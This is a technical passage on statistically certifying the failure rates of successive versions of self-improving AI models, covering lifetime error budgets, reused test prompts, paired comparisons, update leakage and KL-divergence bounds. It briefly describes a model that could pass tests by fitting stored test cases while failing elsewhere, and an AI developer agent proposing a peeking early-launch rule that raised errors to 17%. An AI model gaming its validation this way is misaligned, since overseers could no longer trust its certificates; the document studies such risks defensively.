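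With recycling, the number of queries a test needs depends on how many earlier versions were rejected instead of how many were tested. If ten of the first 99 versions failed, the hundredth needs 829,000 clean queries instead of 1.27 million. If none failed, it needs 349,000. The tester could assign the whole 5% to the first level and use 300,000 queries for every version, but then the first rejection would end the series because nothing would be left for the next level. Good versions can also be rejected by bad luck, so recycling reduces the number of queries most for models whose failure rates are far below the threshold.

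### Lifetime guarantees in experiments

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, turn these principles into a procedure called *continual validation*. It applies to AI agents that analyse data and reach a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to launch a product feature. They want to limit *Type I errors*, which here means saying yes when the right answer is no. They allow a 5% chance of this error in each decision and a lifetime error of 0.5%. A single update can change the error rate drastically. They cite an agent with a 10% target whose estimated error rate rose from 8.2% to 78% after Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5.

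For each proposed update, the validator freezes the new version and simulates new datasets for which the right answer is no. The datasets cover several scenarios, which may differ in features such as sample size or dropout rate. The validator then runs the version on all the datasets and calculates an upper confidence bound on its error rate in each scenario. The version goes into use only if every bound is at most 4.52%. The validator sets aside a fifth of the error budget for uncertainty about a standard analysis that serves as a reference, then sets the confidence levels using the schedule 6δ/(π²k²). Comparing the version with this reference also reduces the number of simulations, as the next section explains.

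The limit is 4.52% instead of 5% to leave room for a mistake by the validator. If every version in use is within the limit, each decision has at most a 4.52% chance of a Type I error. The chance that the validator let a bad version through is at most 0.5%, in which case the error could be certain. The combined chance is at most 0.0452 + 0.005 × (1 − 0.0452), or about 5%.

The validator doesn't have to divide its error level among the scenarios. A bad version exceeds the limit in at least one scenario, and to be deployed it must pass the test in that scenario, which happens with probability at most δₖ. A tester who sets separate thresholds for, say, medical questions and coding tasks can likewise use the full error level for each category, though every added category needs its own queries and makes the test harder to pass.

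The researchers tested the procedure on two agents. One decided whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body the same way as a reference product, and the other decided whether to launch new features in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and the researchers ran each method 20 times. When every update was deployed unchecked, the highest error rates were 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for the product agent. With continual validation, they were at most 4.5% and 4.4%.

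A validator could keep error rates low by rejecting everything, so the researchers also measured *power*, the chance of saying yes when yes is right. They compared it with that of an oracle that accepted updates using precise estimates of each version's error rate and power. Continual validation reached 82% of the oracle's power for the drug agent and 96% for the product agent. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed checking the data every day and launching as soon as the result looked good, which raised the error rate to 17%. After the validator rejected this, Claude proposed a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence.

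Weaker checks gave mixed results. A check that used a fixed set of simulated studies accepted versions with error rates above 5% in a fifth of the drug agent's runs, but in none of the product agent's. With a check that tested only whether an update increased power, the product agent's error rate reached 81.7%.

These results show that the procedure can reject bad updates without blocking most of the progress. They are weak evidence that the lifetime error is below 0.5%, because even if it were 5%, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no violation in 20 runs. That claim has to rest on the proof, which covers only the scenarios in the validation set. In other scenarios, the drug agent's error rate occasionally exceeded 5% but never rose above 5.8%.

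Validation also took unusually little compute in these experiments, because fixed code carried out the analyses and the validator could evaluate the decision rules without running a language model. If an agent can only choose from a fixed list of analyses, the validator can count an error whenever *any* analysis on the list would have made one. The resulting bound holds whichever model chooses, so the developer can replace the model without a new test. This method doesn't work for an assistant that writes free text or runs arbitrary commands, because it has no such list.

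The error rates were also thousands of times higher than one in 100,000. At the error level that Sun and colleagues assign to the tenth update, 230 error-free simulated datasets would be enough to support a limit of 4.52% in one scenario. A limit of one in 100,000 would take 1.06 million error-free datasets.

Wu and colleagues' procedure tests for improvement instead of using a fixed threshold. It builds on the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn, so Statistical Gödel Machines accept a change if a statistical test finds that the candidate scores higher than the current version. The significance levels follow δ/(k(k + 1)), and the procedure limits the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement.

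The first test of the statistical procedure used the settings of a small program for numerical integration, in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each. A simpler rule, which accepted any candidate that did better on eight randomly drawn tasks, accepted at least one change that made the program worse in 76.5% of runs. The statistical procedure accepted no harmful changes. It also ended with slightly better settings, which solved 77.7% of the tasks instead of 75.8%, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing every candidate at the 5% level with no lifetime correction worked as well here and used slightly fewer evaluations.

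The correction made a difference in a second set of simulations, which used an artificial mixture of useful, harmful and neutral changes. Separate tests at 5% accepted at least one change without a benefit in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, and the lifetime procedure did so in 0.15% to 0.20%. Nearly all the reduction came from rejecting neutral changes, since both methods almost never accepted harmful ones. The lifetime procedure also rejected more useful changes. When the largest available improvements were small, it accepted an average of 0.32 useful changes per run, versus 1.30 for the separate tests.

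This loss of useful changes comes partly from a fixed limit of 512 observations per candidate. For one small improvement, the chance of acceptance fell from 29% at an error level of 5% to 4.6% at the level used for the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues calculate that, without more observations, no test at that level could have accepted the improvement more than 14.6% of the time.

They also ran the procedure on a real image classifier, for only two attempts. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate than the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, and the procedure accepted it. The second was 0.016 points less accurate, and the procedure rejected it. The run shows that a system can train its next candidates from a version it has just accepted, but two attempts are too few to estimate how often errors occur over a long series. In a 2026 revision, the researchers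 stopped counting several earlier results as certified improvements because the published confidence bounds did not support them.

Neither project certified rare failures. A test for improvement compares average scores, and an ordinary benchmark can reveal a difference in those. But a version can improve its average score while becoming more likely to fail catastrophically. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

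### Allowing a small share of false certificates

Lifetime control has critics, who argue that it rejects too many improvements. The strictest alternative to it is a share guarantee, and Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, developed one for agents that edit their own prompts, memory and tools. Their method, TRUST, relaxes the error level as the number of accepted versions grows:

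error level = c × (R + 1).

Here R is the number of versions accepted so far, and c is the amount of the error budget that the test uses. The sum of these amounts must not exceed the permitted share.

The rule works because a false certificate makes up a smaller share of the total when there are many others. If the tester has already issued R certificates and then issues a false one, the series will end with at least R + 1 certificates, so the false one adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share that are false. The test makes this mistake with probability at most c × (R + 1), so it adds at most c to the expected share. Across all tests, these additions total no more than the budget.

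If a tester plans 100 tests and accepts a 5% share of false certificates, each test takes 0.05% from the budget. If 90 of the first 99 versions passed, the hundredth test has an error level of 4.55% and needs about 309,000 clean queries. A share guarantee thus needs hardly more queries than separate tests when most versions pass. If none of the 99 passed, the level is 0.05% and the test needs 760,000 queries, the same as under a lifetime guarantee that splits the budget equally among the tests. If every version is bad, a single certificate makes the false share 100%, so limiting the share means limiting the chance of issuing any certificate.

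Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with other acceptance rules on two language models and three benchmarks, with 30 rounds per run. Under the rule that accepted every candidate with a higher score on the validation sample, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates brought no improvement. TRUST reduced this to 2.78%. Of two versions of the lifetime procedure from Statistical Gödel Machines, one accepted no updates and the other accepted three in 30 runs.

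The results support the criticism of lifetime control, but only for small samples, since there were just 200 validation examples. The final scores differed less than the error rates. Averaged over the six combinations of model and benchmark, scores rose by 24.8 percentage points with TRUST and 23.6 with the rule that accepted every apparent gain. TRUST's guarantee was also loose, because the researchers set the permitted share at 30% and counted an update as unacceptable only if it reduced the score by at least 10 points. They corrected for reusing validation examples with a fixed allowance, but they have no method for determining from data how large it should be.

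With a tolerance of this kind, three updates could each lower the score by nine points without any of them counting as an error. According to Wu and colleagues, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem in medical prediction software in 2021 under the name *bio-creep*, meaning a decline through a series of approved updates that are each slightly worse than the last. If a rule lets each version of a model fail 10% more often than its predecessor, the failure rate can grow more than tenfold in 25 updates. Requiring every version to meet the same fixed threshold prevents bio-creep, provided that the certificates are correct. Continual validation also prevents it, by comparing every version with one fixed reference.

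Other researchers guarantee an error rate for each test but not for the whole series. ZayxShawn's method, PACE, runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same problems and bets on the candidate wherever their results differ. It accepts the candidate once the winnings reach 20 times the stake. In ten runs, each with one real improvement among useless edits, PACE accepted only the real improvement every time, while 30% to 42% of the changes accepted by the usual rule, which takes any candidate with a higher score, were false. ZayxShawn also tried a correction across rounds but dropped it because it sometimes missed the real improvement.

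Sengupta's architecture for self-evolving agents, by contrast, uses a fixed lifetime error budget for edits and builds on the method of Wu and colleagues. Sengupta prefers lifetime control on the grounds that an accepted edit is irreversible. Wu and colleagues say more cautiously that a developer can often restore an old version but may not recover the resources spent or the opportunities missed in the meantime. Sengupta leaves open whether published statistical guarantees still hold when an agent generates the data used to judge it.

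The case for lifetime control is stronger for certificates about rare and serious failures than these experiments suggest. Missing a small improvement does little harm if the incumbent is already acceptable, whereas a false certificate may put a dangerous version into use. Lifetime control also requires only moderately more queries if the tester can lengthen the tests. This was not possible in the TRUST experiments because the validation sets were fixed and small.

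### Reusing the same test prompts

All the query counts above assume new prompts for every test. That may be impractical if experts must write each prompt or if each task needs its own realistic environment. A tester might then reuse the same prompts on every version, and the model could adapt to them.

If the model can read the test prompts, no number of them is enough to certify its failure rate. Sun and colleagues show that a version could copy a sound analysis on every stored test case and make errors on everything else. Hiding the prompts and telling the model only whether it passed is much safer, but the model can still adapt to the pass/fail results.

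Suppose each edit adds a new fault that affects one input in 100,000, and the test always uses the same 300,000 prompts. There is a 5% chance that none of the prompts triggers a given fault. The model keeps only the edits that pass. If the test misses a fault once, it will miss it every time, so faults accumulate. After 100 attempted edits, the model has about five faults and fails on about five in 100,000 queries, but it still passes the test. With 300,000 new prompts, a version with five faults would have only about a 3 in 10 million chance of passing.

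Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who learned only whether each change was approved. The developer started from the best possible prediction model, so every change made it worse, and tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases. Testing each change at a 10% error level led to at least one wrong approval in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's accuracy score had risen by at least 0.02, but on average it had actually fallen by 0.025.

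A tester can correct for this by counting the possible histories. If the tester treats everything that does not depend on the test prompts as fixed, including the model's random choices, there is only one possible first candidate. The second can be one of two versions, depending on whether the first passed, and the third can be one of four. Candidate k can be one of 2^(k − 1) versions, one for each possible sequence of earlier passes and failures.

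Each of these possible versions is determined without reference to the prompts, so the ordinary test is valid for each of them taken separately. The tester doesn't know in advance which one will turn up and has to cover them all. If each gets an error level of δₖ/2^(k − 1), the levels at step k add up to δₖ, and those for the whole series add up to δ. The number of clean queries needed for version k is then

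n ≈ (ln(1/δₖ) + (k − 1) × ln 2) / p₀.

The extra term adds about 69,000 queries for every earlier test. With the schedule 6δ/(π²k²), the tenth version needs 1.43 million clean queries instead of 810,000, and the hundredth needs 8.1 million instead of 1.27 million. The tester can run each version on the prompts already collected and add new ones only as the requirement grows. Over 100 versions, this cuts prompts from about 108 million to 8.1 million but raises model calls from 108 million to 451 million. Reuse therefore saves money only if a prompt costs considerably more than a model call.

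In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) count the histories more efficiently. Their method, REUSE, groups them by the number of accepted versions, because there are few ways to accept almost all or almost none of the candidates and very many ways to accept half. In the running example with one candidate per round, their formula requires about 2.1 million clean queries for the hundredth version if all earlier versions passed, and 8.6 million if half did. They also prove that, for a certain class of tests, the required evidence must grow at a comparable rate, or an adaptive model can eventually cause a false acceptance.

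One test of REUSE used a system that searched for better ways to predict forest cover from map data. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round, and the same 2,000 test examples were used throughout. Always accepting the best-scoring candidate led to 75 false acceptances in 30 runs, almost a fifth of all acceptances under that rule. REUSE made no false acceptances and achieved nearly the same final improvement, 7.02 percentage points compared with 7.04.

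Dividing the error budget equally over all 1,600 possible comparisons also produced no false acceptances, even though this method doesn't account for adaptation to the test set. The experiment therefore doesn't show that counting histories was necessary in practice. The equal division achieved much less improvement, only 2.35 points, probably because REUSE uses more of its budget early, when large improvements are still available. REUSE's error level for a first-round comparison is 50 times higher. With 10,000 test examples, the gap in improvement almost disappeared.

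Feng and colleagues make reuse less restrictive in a different way, by combining the tree of histories with alpha-recycling. In a simulation with 15 proposed updates, most of them beneficial, dividing the error budget equally over the whole tree led to two approvals on average, and recycling raised this to 4.5. With their best method, which raised it to 5.5, developers describe in advance how they expect to update the model, and the method uses the similarity between the planned and actual updates. A developer who only retrains on new data stays close to such a plan, but a model that invents its own changes may not.

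Studies of reused benchmarks often find less overfitting than the theory allows, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, so the worst case these corrections guard against may be rare. But those studies concern ordinary performance scores, and a small amount of overfitting that barely affects an average could still hide several failures in 100,000 queries.

The tester can also draw prompts at random from a fixed pool for each new test. Wu and colleagues prove that this is valid even if some prompts appeared in earlier tests, as long as nobody chooses the candidate after seeing the new draw. The certificate then covers only the failure rate on that pool. Their image pool contained 49,968 items, and a pool of that size could easily include no example of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 real queries. The model could also learn the pool over time.

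Reusing prompts also makes it harder for developers to repair the failures a test finds. The count of histories assumes that they learn only whether a version passed. If the tester also told them the position of the first failed prompt in a list of one million, there would be about a million possible answers instead of two, and covering them would add roughly 1.4 million queries to the next test. Showing them the prompt itself would reveal even more. If every test uses new prompts, developers can study every failure immediately afterward without invalidating the guarantee for the next version.

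## Comparing the new version with the old one on the same queries

The tests described so far use no evidence from earlier versions, even when a candidate differs from a certified incumbent by a single sentence in its prompt. A *paired* test is meant to exploit this similarity. Both versions are run on the same queries, and only the queries where their results differ are used in the comparison.

### New failures and repaired failures

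Each failure of the new version is either one that the old version shares or a new one. Each failure of the old version is either one that the new version shares or one that the update has repaired. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels the shared failures:

p_new = p_old + P(new fails, old does not) − P(old fails, new does not).

This identity is exact. If identical outputs always receive the same verdict, a new failure can occur only where the two outputs differ. The rate of new failures is therefore at most the *disagreement rate*, the share of queries on which the versions give different outputs or decisions, and

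p_new ≤ p_old + disagreement rate.

Sun and colleagues turn the identity into a confidence bound for their continual validation procedure. They compare each new version with a fixed reference whose error rate is at most b, and count new and repaired errors on the same simulated datasets:

paired bound = b + (upper limit on new errors) − (lower limit on repaired errors).

They also calculate an ordinary bound from the new version's errors alone and use the smaller of this and the paired bound. Half of the test's error level goes to the ordinary bound, and a quarter goes to each of the two limits in the paired bound. The upper limit on new errors is above zero even if none occurred, so an exact copy of the reference passes the paired test only if b is below the target.

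In one example, the reference has an error rate of 4% and the target is 4.52%. A new version that adds no errors passes the paired test after 1,414 datasets per scenario. The ordinary test needs 28,008, because it must distinguish 4% from 4.52% in a count that varies by chance. When the margin between reference and target shrinks to 0.1 percentage points, the paired test needs 7,402 datasets and the ordinary test 796,052. Most of this advantage disappears if the new version makes as many errors as the reference but on different datasets. If it fails on 1.2% of datasets that the reference got right and fixes the reference's errors on another 1.2%, pairing reduces the number of datasets needed only by a factor of 1.2.

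### Labelling only the disagreements

Pairing also reduces the number of outputs that somebody has to check. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, developed DISCERN, which tests whether an update to a classifier raises its error rate by less than a tolerance ε. If the two versions give the same answer to a query, they are both right or both wrong, so a *label* (the correct answer, usually provided by a person) would give no information about the difference in their error rates.

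DISCERN first runs both versions on unlabelled traffic and computes a confidence sequence for the disagreement rate. Once the upper limit falls below ε, it certifies the update without any labels. If the disagreement rate is too high, the tester labels a random sample of the disagreements and weights each one by 1/π, where π is the probability of selecting it, to account for the disagreements left unlabelled. A second model may assign a higher π to disagreements that look suspicious. If that model chooses badly, the tester needs more labels, but the result remains valid as long as the choice does not depend on the label itself. Labelling a query because a user complained about the answer breaks this condition.

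The saving depends on the disagreement rate, ρ. Measuring the difference to within ε takes about ρ/ε² queries, multiplied by a factor that depends on the error level. A tester who cannot see where the versions disagree has to label all of those queries. DISCERN labels only the share ρ on which they disagree, or about ρ²/ε². Balachandran proves that these rates are the best possible for both kinds of tester, apart from logarithmic factors. At a disagreement rate of 5%, seeing the disagreements cuts the number of labels by a factor of about 20.

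The experiments covered 715 pairs of small classifiers and 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. At a tolerance of one percentage point, DISCERN certified the update without any labels in 56% of 1,672 audits of benign updates. When benign updates disagreed with the old version too often for this, the median audit took 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling everything. DISCERN also raised an alarm on 651 of 660 test streams in which the update had reduced accuracy by at least two percentage points, and it raised none on harmless updates.

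Balachandran's guarantees don't cover open-ended output that a judge has to assess. They require identical predictions on a query to always incur the same loss, which is true for class labels but may not be for a judge's opinion of a text. Checking only the disagreements also leaves few free-text outputs unchecked, because two versions seldom produce the same wording. Usama and Qadir ran an unchanged 7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on 2,000 chat prompts, changing only how many prompts it processed together, and 83% of the responses differed. After ordinary fine-tuning, more than 99% differed. The method works best for outputs that take few forms, such as class labels or commands.

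### Why rare failures still take as many queries

A tolerance of one percentage point is 1,000 times the threshold in the running example. If two versions disagree on 5% of queries, the disagreement bound allows the new version's failure rate to be up to five percentage points higher than the old one's. Nearly all of the disagreements may be harmless, but the disagreement rate doesn't measure how many are. To give a useful bound, the disagreement rate would have to be below one in 100,000. Usama and Qadir found that even unchanged models gave different answers to 0.4% to 1.2% of multiple-choice questions when the batch size changed.

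The tester can instead check every disagreement and bound the rate of new failures directly. Suppose an earlier test has shown that the incumbent fails at most once in 200,000 queries, half the permitted rate. The candidate may then add at most another failure per 200,000 queries. Ruling out a higher rate of new failures takes

ln(20) / 0.000005 ≈ 600,000 queries

without a new failure, even if the tester spends the whole 5% error level on this one bound. A fresh zero-failure test takes only 300,000. The paired test needs more because it has to fit the new failures into the part of the threshold that the incumbent has left over, while the fresh test has the whole threshold available. Even if the incumbent were known never to fail, the two tests would need the same number.

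The paired test needs far fewer judgements. If the versions disagree on 5% of 600,000 queries, the judge has to check 30,000 pairs of outputs, compared with 300,000 single outputs in a fresh test. With a judge that raises a false alarm on one sound output in 1,000, checking the candidate's output in each pair produces about 30 false alarms instead of 300. But the tester has to run both versions on every query, which takes 1.2 million runs instead of 300,000. Counting each pair as one judgement, the paired test is cheaper only if a judgement costs more than 3.3 times as much as a run. If the incumbent is already answering the same queries for real users, only the candidate's 600,000 runs are extra, and the paired test is cheaper if a judgement costs more than about 1.1 times as much as a run.

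The tester cannot reduce the work further by checking only a sample of the disagreements, as DISCERN does. If they check one disagreement in ten, they miss nine in ten new failures and need ten times as many queries to reach the same bound.

Pairing can save queries when the incumbent's failure rate is already close to the threshold, as in Sun and colleagues' example. Suppose the incumbent fails eight times in a million queries and the candidate fails on exactly the same ones. The lower bound for sequential tests implies that certifying the candidate by itself takes at least 14 million queries on average. The tester could instead use about 52 million queries once to establish that the incumbent's rate is at most nine in a million. Each later candidate that adds no failures would then need only three million paired queries, or six million runs. After about seven versions, this takes fewer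 runs in total than certifying each version by itself, but a developer would usually do better to reduce the failure rate.

### Changes that affect only part of the traffic

The number of queries falls much further if the tester can prove that the update has no effect on most of them. Suppose that a change can affect only a share m of the traffic, such as requests about tax. On all other queries the new version behaves exactly as the old one did and cannot add any failures. The tester draws queries only from the affected traffic. If n of them produce no failure, the failure rate within that traffic is at most about ln(1/δ)/n, and it contributes only m times as much to the overall rate. To limit the added failure rate to ε, the tester therefore needs

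n ≈ m × ln(1/δ) / ε.

If the update affects only tax requests, which make up 1% of traffic, and is allowed to add at most one failure per 200,000 queries overall, the tester needs to run about 6,000 tax requests instead of 600,000 queries from all traffic. The tester doesn't need to run the old version, because every failure in the affected traffic can be counted as new. The bound on added failures grows in proportion to the share of traffic affected, so the tester has to recalculate it if tax requests become more common.

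The hard part is proving that the rest of the traffic is unaffected, because changing a prompt or the weights of a language model can in principle affect its answer to any query. A simple way to enforce the limit is a *router*, a separate program that sends only the affected kind of query to the new version and everything else to the old one. Usama and Qadir considered a router that used a language model to recognise the relevant queries, but it recognised only 63% to 77% of them, so the system lost 10% to 25% of the intended change. The missed queries go to the old version, which reduces the benefit of the update but does not add failures. If the router sends some unrelated queries to the new version, the tester must include them in m and sample them too. Developers also have to keep every old version running for as long as the router sends queries to it.

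### Declared limits on what an update changes

Developers often intend an update to affect only one subject. Usama and Qadir measured how well real updates stay within such limits. In their scheme, *declared change envelopes*, the developer describes the region of inputs that the update should affect and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the description before training, so the developer can't redraw the region later to fit the result. Any decision that changes outside the region counts as *leakage*, whether the change is good or bad. Measuring leakage requires no labels because it only compares the two models' decisions.

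In one study, researchers fine-tuned several language models on narrow tasks and compared the old and new versions' decisions on questions from eleven domains, nearly all multiple-choice. For the updates that taught medical or legal knowledge, or a new filing rule for news, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell within the declared region. A medical update to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed 22.1% of its answers to medical questions and 9.9% of its answers to others. Accuracy on the non-medical questions rose by 1.1 percentage points, so a benchmark score would not have revealed the problem, even though 7.7% of those answers had switched between right and wrong.

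Usama and Qadir trained models to file science and technology news under business, and the update spread to other tasks. In the training questions, science and technology was always option D and business was always option C. The models learned to prefer C in general, and 82% to 84% of their changed decisions outside news classification moved to C. Shuffling the options during training reduced leakage on the Qwen model from 21.8% to 7.9%.

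A training method called *anchoring* reduced leakage much more. It adds a penalty when the updated model's answer probabilities move away from the incumbent's on a set of unlabelled prompts in the same format as real queries. With anchoring, leakage from the filing rule on the Qwen model fell from 21.8% to between 1.1% and 1.6%, depending on the strength of the penalty, and the model still learned the rule. Leakage from the medical update fell from 9.9% to between 1.4% and 3.3%, but the model lost part of its small gain in medical accuracy. None of these medical, legal or filing updates could be certified at a leakage limit of 5% without anchoring, but all six combinations of these updates with the two main models could be certified with it, after 200 to 1,750 queries from outside the declared region.

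Usama and Qadir could not certify any update for open-ended chat, even at a limit of 10%. Changing only the batch size altered the substance of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's, as judged by a larger language model. Tiny rounding differences can change one word, and the rest of a long response then develops differently. Anchored updates altered 23% to 36% of responses. On Qwen, this was close to the effect of a tiny random change to the weights, and on Llama it was sometimes larger. Certifying chat would require software that gives the same result for every batch size, or a test that measures only the changes beyond this background level.

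Anchoring makes an update more predictable, but the remaining leakage is far too high for the formula with m. Leakage of 1.1% means about one in 90 decisions outside the declared region still changes, and each of those could be a new failure. An average can also hide a severe local change. One anchored update that taught the Qwen model false facts had an overall leakage of only 5.3%, but it changed about 90% of the model's answers about closely related facts, and those answers should have stayed the same.

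### Certifying the parts that stay the same

A self-modifying model often runs inside software that it cannot change, and this software may limit what any version can do. For example, Sun and colleagues' bound for agents with a fixed list of analyses, described in the previous section, holds even for a model that always makes the worst choice. For the bound to hold, the software has to enforce the list, and the model must not calculate any number that enters the decision.

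The same method could work for an assistant with 50 permitted actions. For each of 300,000 queries, the tester checks whether any of the 50 would cause a failure. If none would on any query, a single certificate at one in 100,000 covers every later version that uses the same actions, without running a model. This takes 15 million checks, which is feasible if a program can make them.

The disadvantage is that the actions' risks add up. If each action would be harmful in one situation in a million, and these situations do not overlap, the combined rate is one in 20,000, five times the threshold. Sun and colleagues give a milder example from drug trials. Two statistical tests for whether a drug product is equivalent to a reference product each had an error rate close to 5%, but using the second whenever the first failed to show equivalence raised the error rate to 5.87%.

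The certificate has to cover the worst choice because a filter's success rate depends on the model behind it. A filter that blocks 99.9% of an old version's harmful commands may block a far smaller share of a new version's if the new version words them differently. But a rule that makes file deletion impossible still works on the new version, as long as the rule is unchanged.

Some changes need no new test because they can only make the system more cautious. Sun and colleagues prove that an agent's error rate cannot rise if the only change is that it hands more cases to a human. The same holds for an extra check that can only veto an action. But if the human can also approve actions that the agent would have declined, the human and agent together form a new decision procedure that needs its own test. A change that cannot affect any decision, such as a new report format, also needs no test,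 provided that the developers prove that the code behind every decision is identical and don't just observe identical results in a sample.

For changes to the weights, a similar approach is to certify a whole region of possible weights at once. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) computes a region in which every setting of the weights meets a given requirement, and moves any proposed update to a point inside it. If a tester fixed such a region, then drew 300,000 new queries and proved that no setting in the region fails on any of them, the zero-failure test would cover every version in the region. The region has to be large enough to allow useful updates, since one that contains only the current weights is trivially safe but permits none. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a verifier whose guarantee holds with certainty for all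 weights within a fixed distance of a starting point, but only for a stated set of scenarios, so verification has to start again if the scenarios change.

### Reweighting old logs

A language model assigns a probability to each output it might produce, and the tester can compare these probabilities across versions. This makes it possible to estimate a new version's failure rate from the old version's logs. Each logged output receives a weight, called a *likelihood ratio*:

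w = P_new(output | query) / P_old(output | query).

Each logged failure gets a weight w = P_new / P_old, where P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the new and old versions produce that output. If the new version is twice as likely as the old version to produce an output, that output counts double. The estimate of p_new, the new version's failure rate, is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of logged queries. This works because the old version produces a given failing output with probability P_old, and multiplying by w turns this into P_new. Adding up P_new over all failing outputs gives the new version's failure rate. The tester has to calculate the new version's probabilities for the logged outputs, but does not have to generate new outputs or have the logged ones judged again.

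Reweighting can give an early warning. Suppose the incumbent's logs contain ten failures in three million queries, or 3.3 in a million. If those ten outputs are on average four times as likely under the candidate, its estimated failure rate is 40 in three million, or about 13 in a million. This exceeds the threshold, so the developer can reconsider the candidate before running a full test.

A low estimate proves much less, because the logs may lack the outputs that matter. Suppose the old version produces a harmful output once in ten million queries and the new version produces it once in 10,000. The correct weight for that output is 1,000, but a log of 300,000 queries to the old version has a 97% chance of not containing it. Every weight in the log could then be close to one even though the new version fails ten times as often as the threshold allows.

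A guarantee requires a limit W on the weight of every possible output, including outputs nobody has seen. The new failure rate is then at most W × p_old, and 300,000 clean queries from the old version support a bound of W in 100,000 for the new one. For long outputs, W is usually too large to be useful. A language model builds its output from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an update can raise each token's probability by 1%, an output of 500 tokens can become 1.01^500, or about 145, times as likely. Keeping W below 2 would require a limit of about 0.14% per token. If the old version always chooses its most probable token, it never produces most other outputs, and no finite W exists for a new version that produces any of them.

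The method is more promising for systems that choose from a small set of actions and give each one a minimum probability. If the old version chose every action at least 1% of the time, W could not exceed 100. According to Balachandran, in 2021 Karampatziakis and colleagues built anytime-valid confidence sequences from such weights and used them to decide when to deploy such a system. The logs also have to be independent of the candidate. A model that has trained on its own logs may have learned to avoid the failures they contain, so its weights on those failures would be misleadingly low.

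### What a small divergence allows

Developers often limit how much an update changes a model's output probabilities by penalising the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new and old versions. KL(new, old) is the average of ln(P_new/P_old) over the new version's outputs, measured in *nats*. It is zero if the two versions assign the same probabilities. A small divergence does not guarantee a similar failure rate.

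It does give a bound. Reducing each output to a verdict of failure or no failure discards information, so the verdicts cannot differ more than the outputs did. With the relative entropy kl from the section on watching results come in, this principle, the *data-processing inequality*, gives

kl(p_new‖p_old) ≤ KL(new, old).

Suppose the old version fails once in 100,000 queries and the divergence is 0.01 nats. The highest permitted p_new solves

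p_new × ln(p_new / 0.00001) + (1 − p_new) × ln((1 − p_new) / 0.99999) = 0.01.

The solution is a failure rate of about 0.0023, which makes the first term about 0.0123 and the second about −0.0023. So with a divergence of 0.01 nats, the failure rate can rise from one in 100,000 to about one in 440, or 226 times the threshold.

This bound is the tightest possible given only the divergence and the old failure rate. An update could raise the probability of every failing output by a factor of 226 and lower all others very slightly, and the divergence would be 0.01 nats. The divergence is an average over outputs, so a large change to so few of them barely raises it. If the developer measures the divergence in the other direction, as KL(old, new), the same 0.01 nats allow a failure rate of about 1%, because that average gives even less weight to outputs the old version rarely produced.

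If the old version fails at most once in 200,000 queries, the divergence has to be below about 0.0000019 nats to keep the new version within the threshold of one failure in 100,000 queries. Practical updates diverge far more. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, even the anchored versions with little leakage had divergences of around 0.01 nats for a single answer letter, measured as KL(old, new).

*Total variation distance*, another common measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two versions assign to any set of outputs. Failures are one such set, so the failure rate can rise by at most this distance. The distance would have to be below one in 100,000 to be useful here. Deriving it from the KL divergence by the usual formula, √(KL/2), gives an even looser limit, since a divergence of 0.01 nats would allow the failure rate to rise by seven percentage points.

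KL divergence does predict common changes well. Across 256 updated models, Usama and Qadir found a rank correlation of 0.94 between leakage and the divergence from the old version outside the declared region. They also proved that an answer to a multiple-choice question can change only if the divergence on that question is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the old version's two highest option probabilities. A developer can check this condition on unlabelled prompts before any audit. Of 99 models for which this check predicted that less than 10% of answers could change, 93 had leakage below 5%. A developer can use the check to discard candidates that have changed too much, but the others still need a test for rare failures.

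### How allowances add up

Comparing each version with its predecessor allows bio-creep, the gradual decline described in the previous section. If each update may raise the failure rate by up to ε, K updates may raise it by up to K × ε, even if every certificate is correct. Balachandran extends DISCERN to a series of updates with a lifetime error budget, but the tolerances still accumulate.

When failures are rare, dividing the remaining margin among the updates takes many queries. Suppose again that the first version fails at most once in 200,000 queries, and the developer plans five updates. Each update may add at most one failure per million queries. Confirming this takes three million paired queries per update, or 15 million in total, while five fresh zero-failure tests need only 1.5 million. These query counts assume an error level of 5% for each test, and a lifetime guarantee would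 raise all of them.

Divergences can accumulate even faster. If each version diverges from its predecessor by 0.01 nats, the permitted failure rate rises from 0.001% to 0.23% after the first update, 1.2% after the second and 3.0% after the third. Limits on likelihood ratios multiply, so if each of three updates allows the failure rate to double, together they allow it to rise eightfold.

A fixed reference, as in continual validation, avoids this accumulation. Usama and Qadir applied four anchored updates in sequence to each of two models. Outside all the declared regions, the final models differed from the originals on 4.3% and 5.8% of questions. Comparing the final models directly with the originals gave bounds of 5.2% and 6.8%. Summing the certified limits for the separate updates gave looser bounds of 12.0% and 17.6%, partly because a sum counts a question again each time its answer changes.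 Without anchoring, the final models differed on 19.0% and 41.1% of questions.

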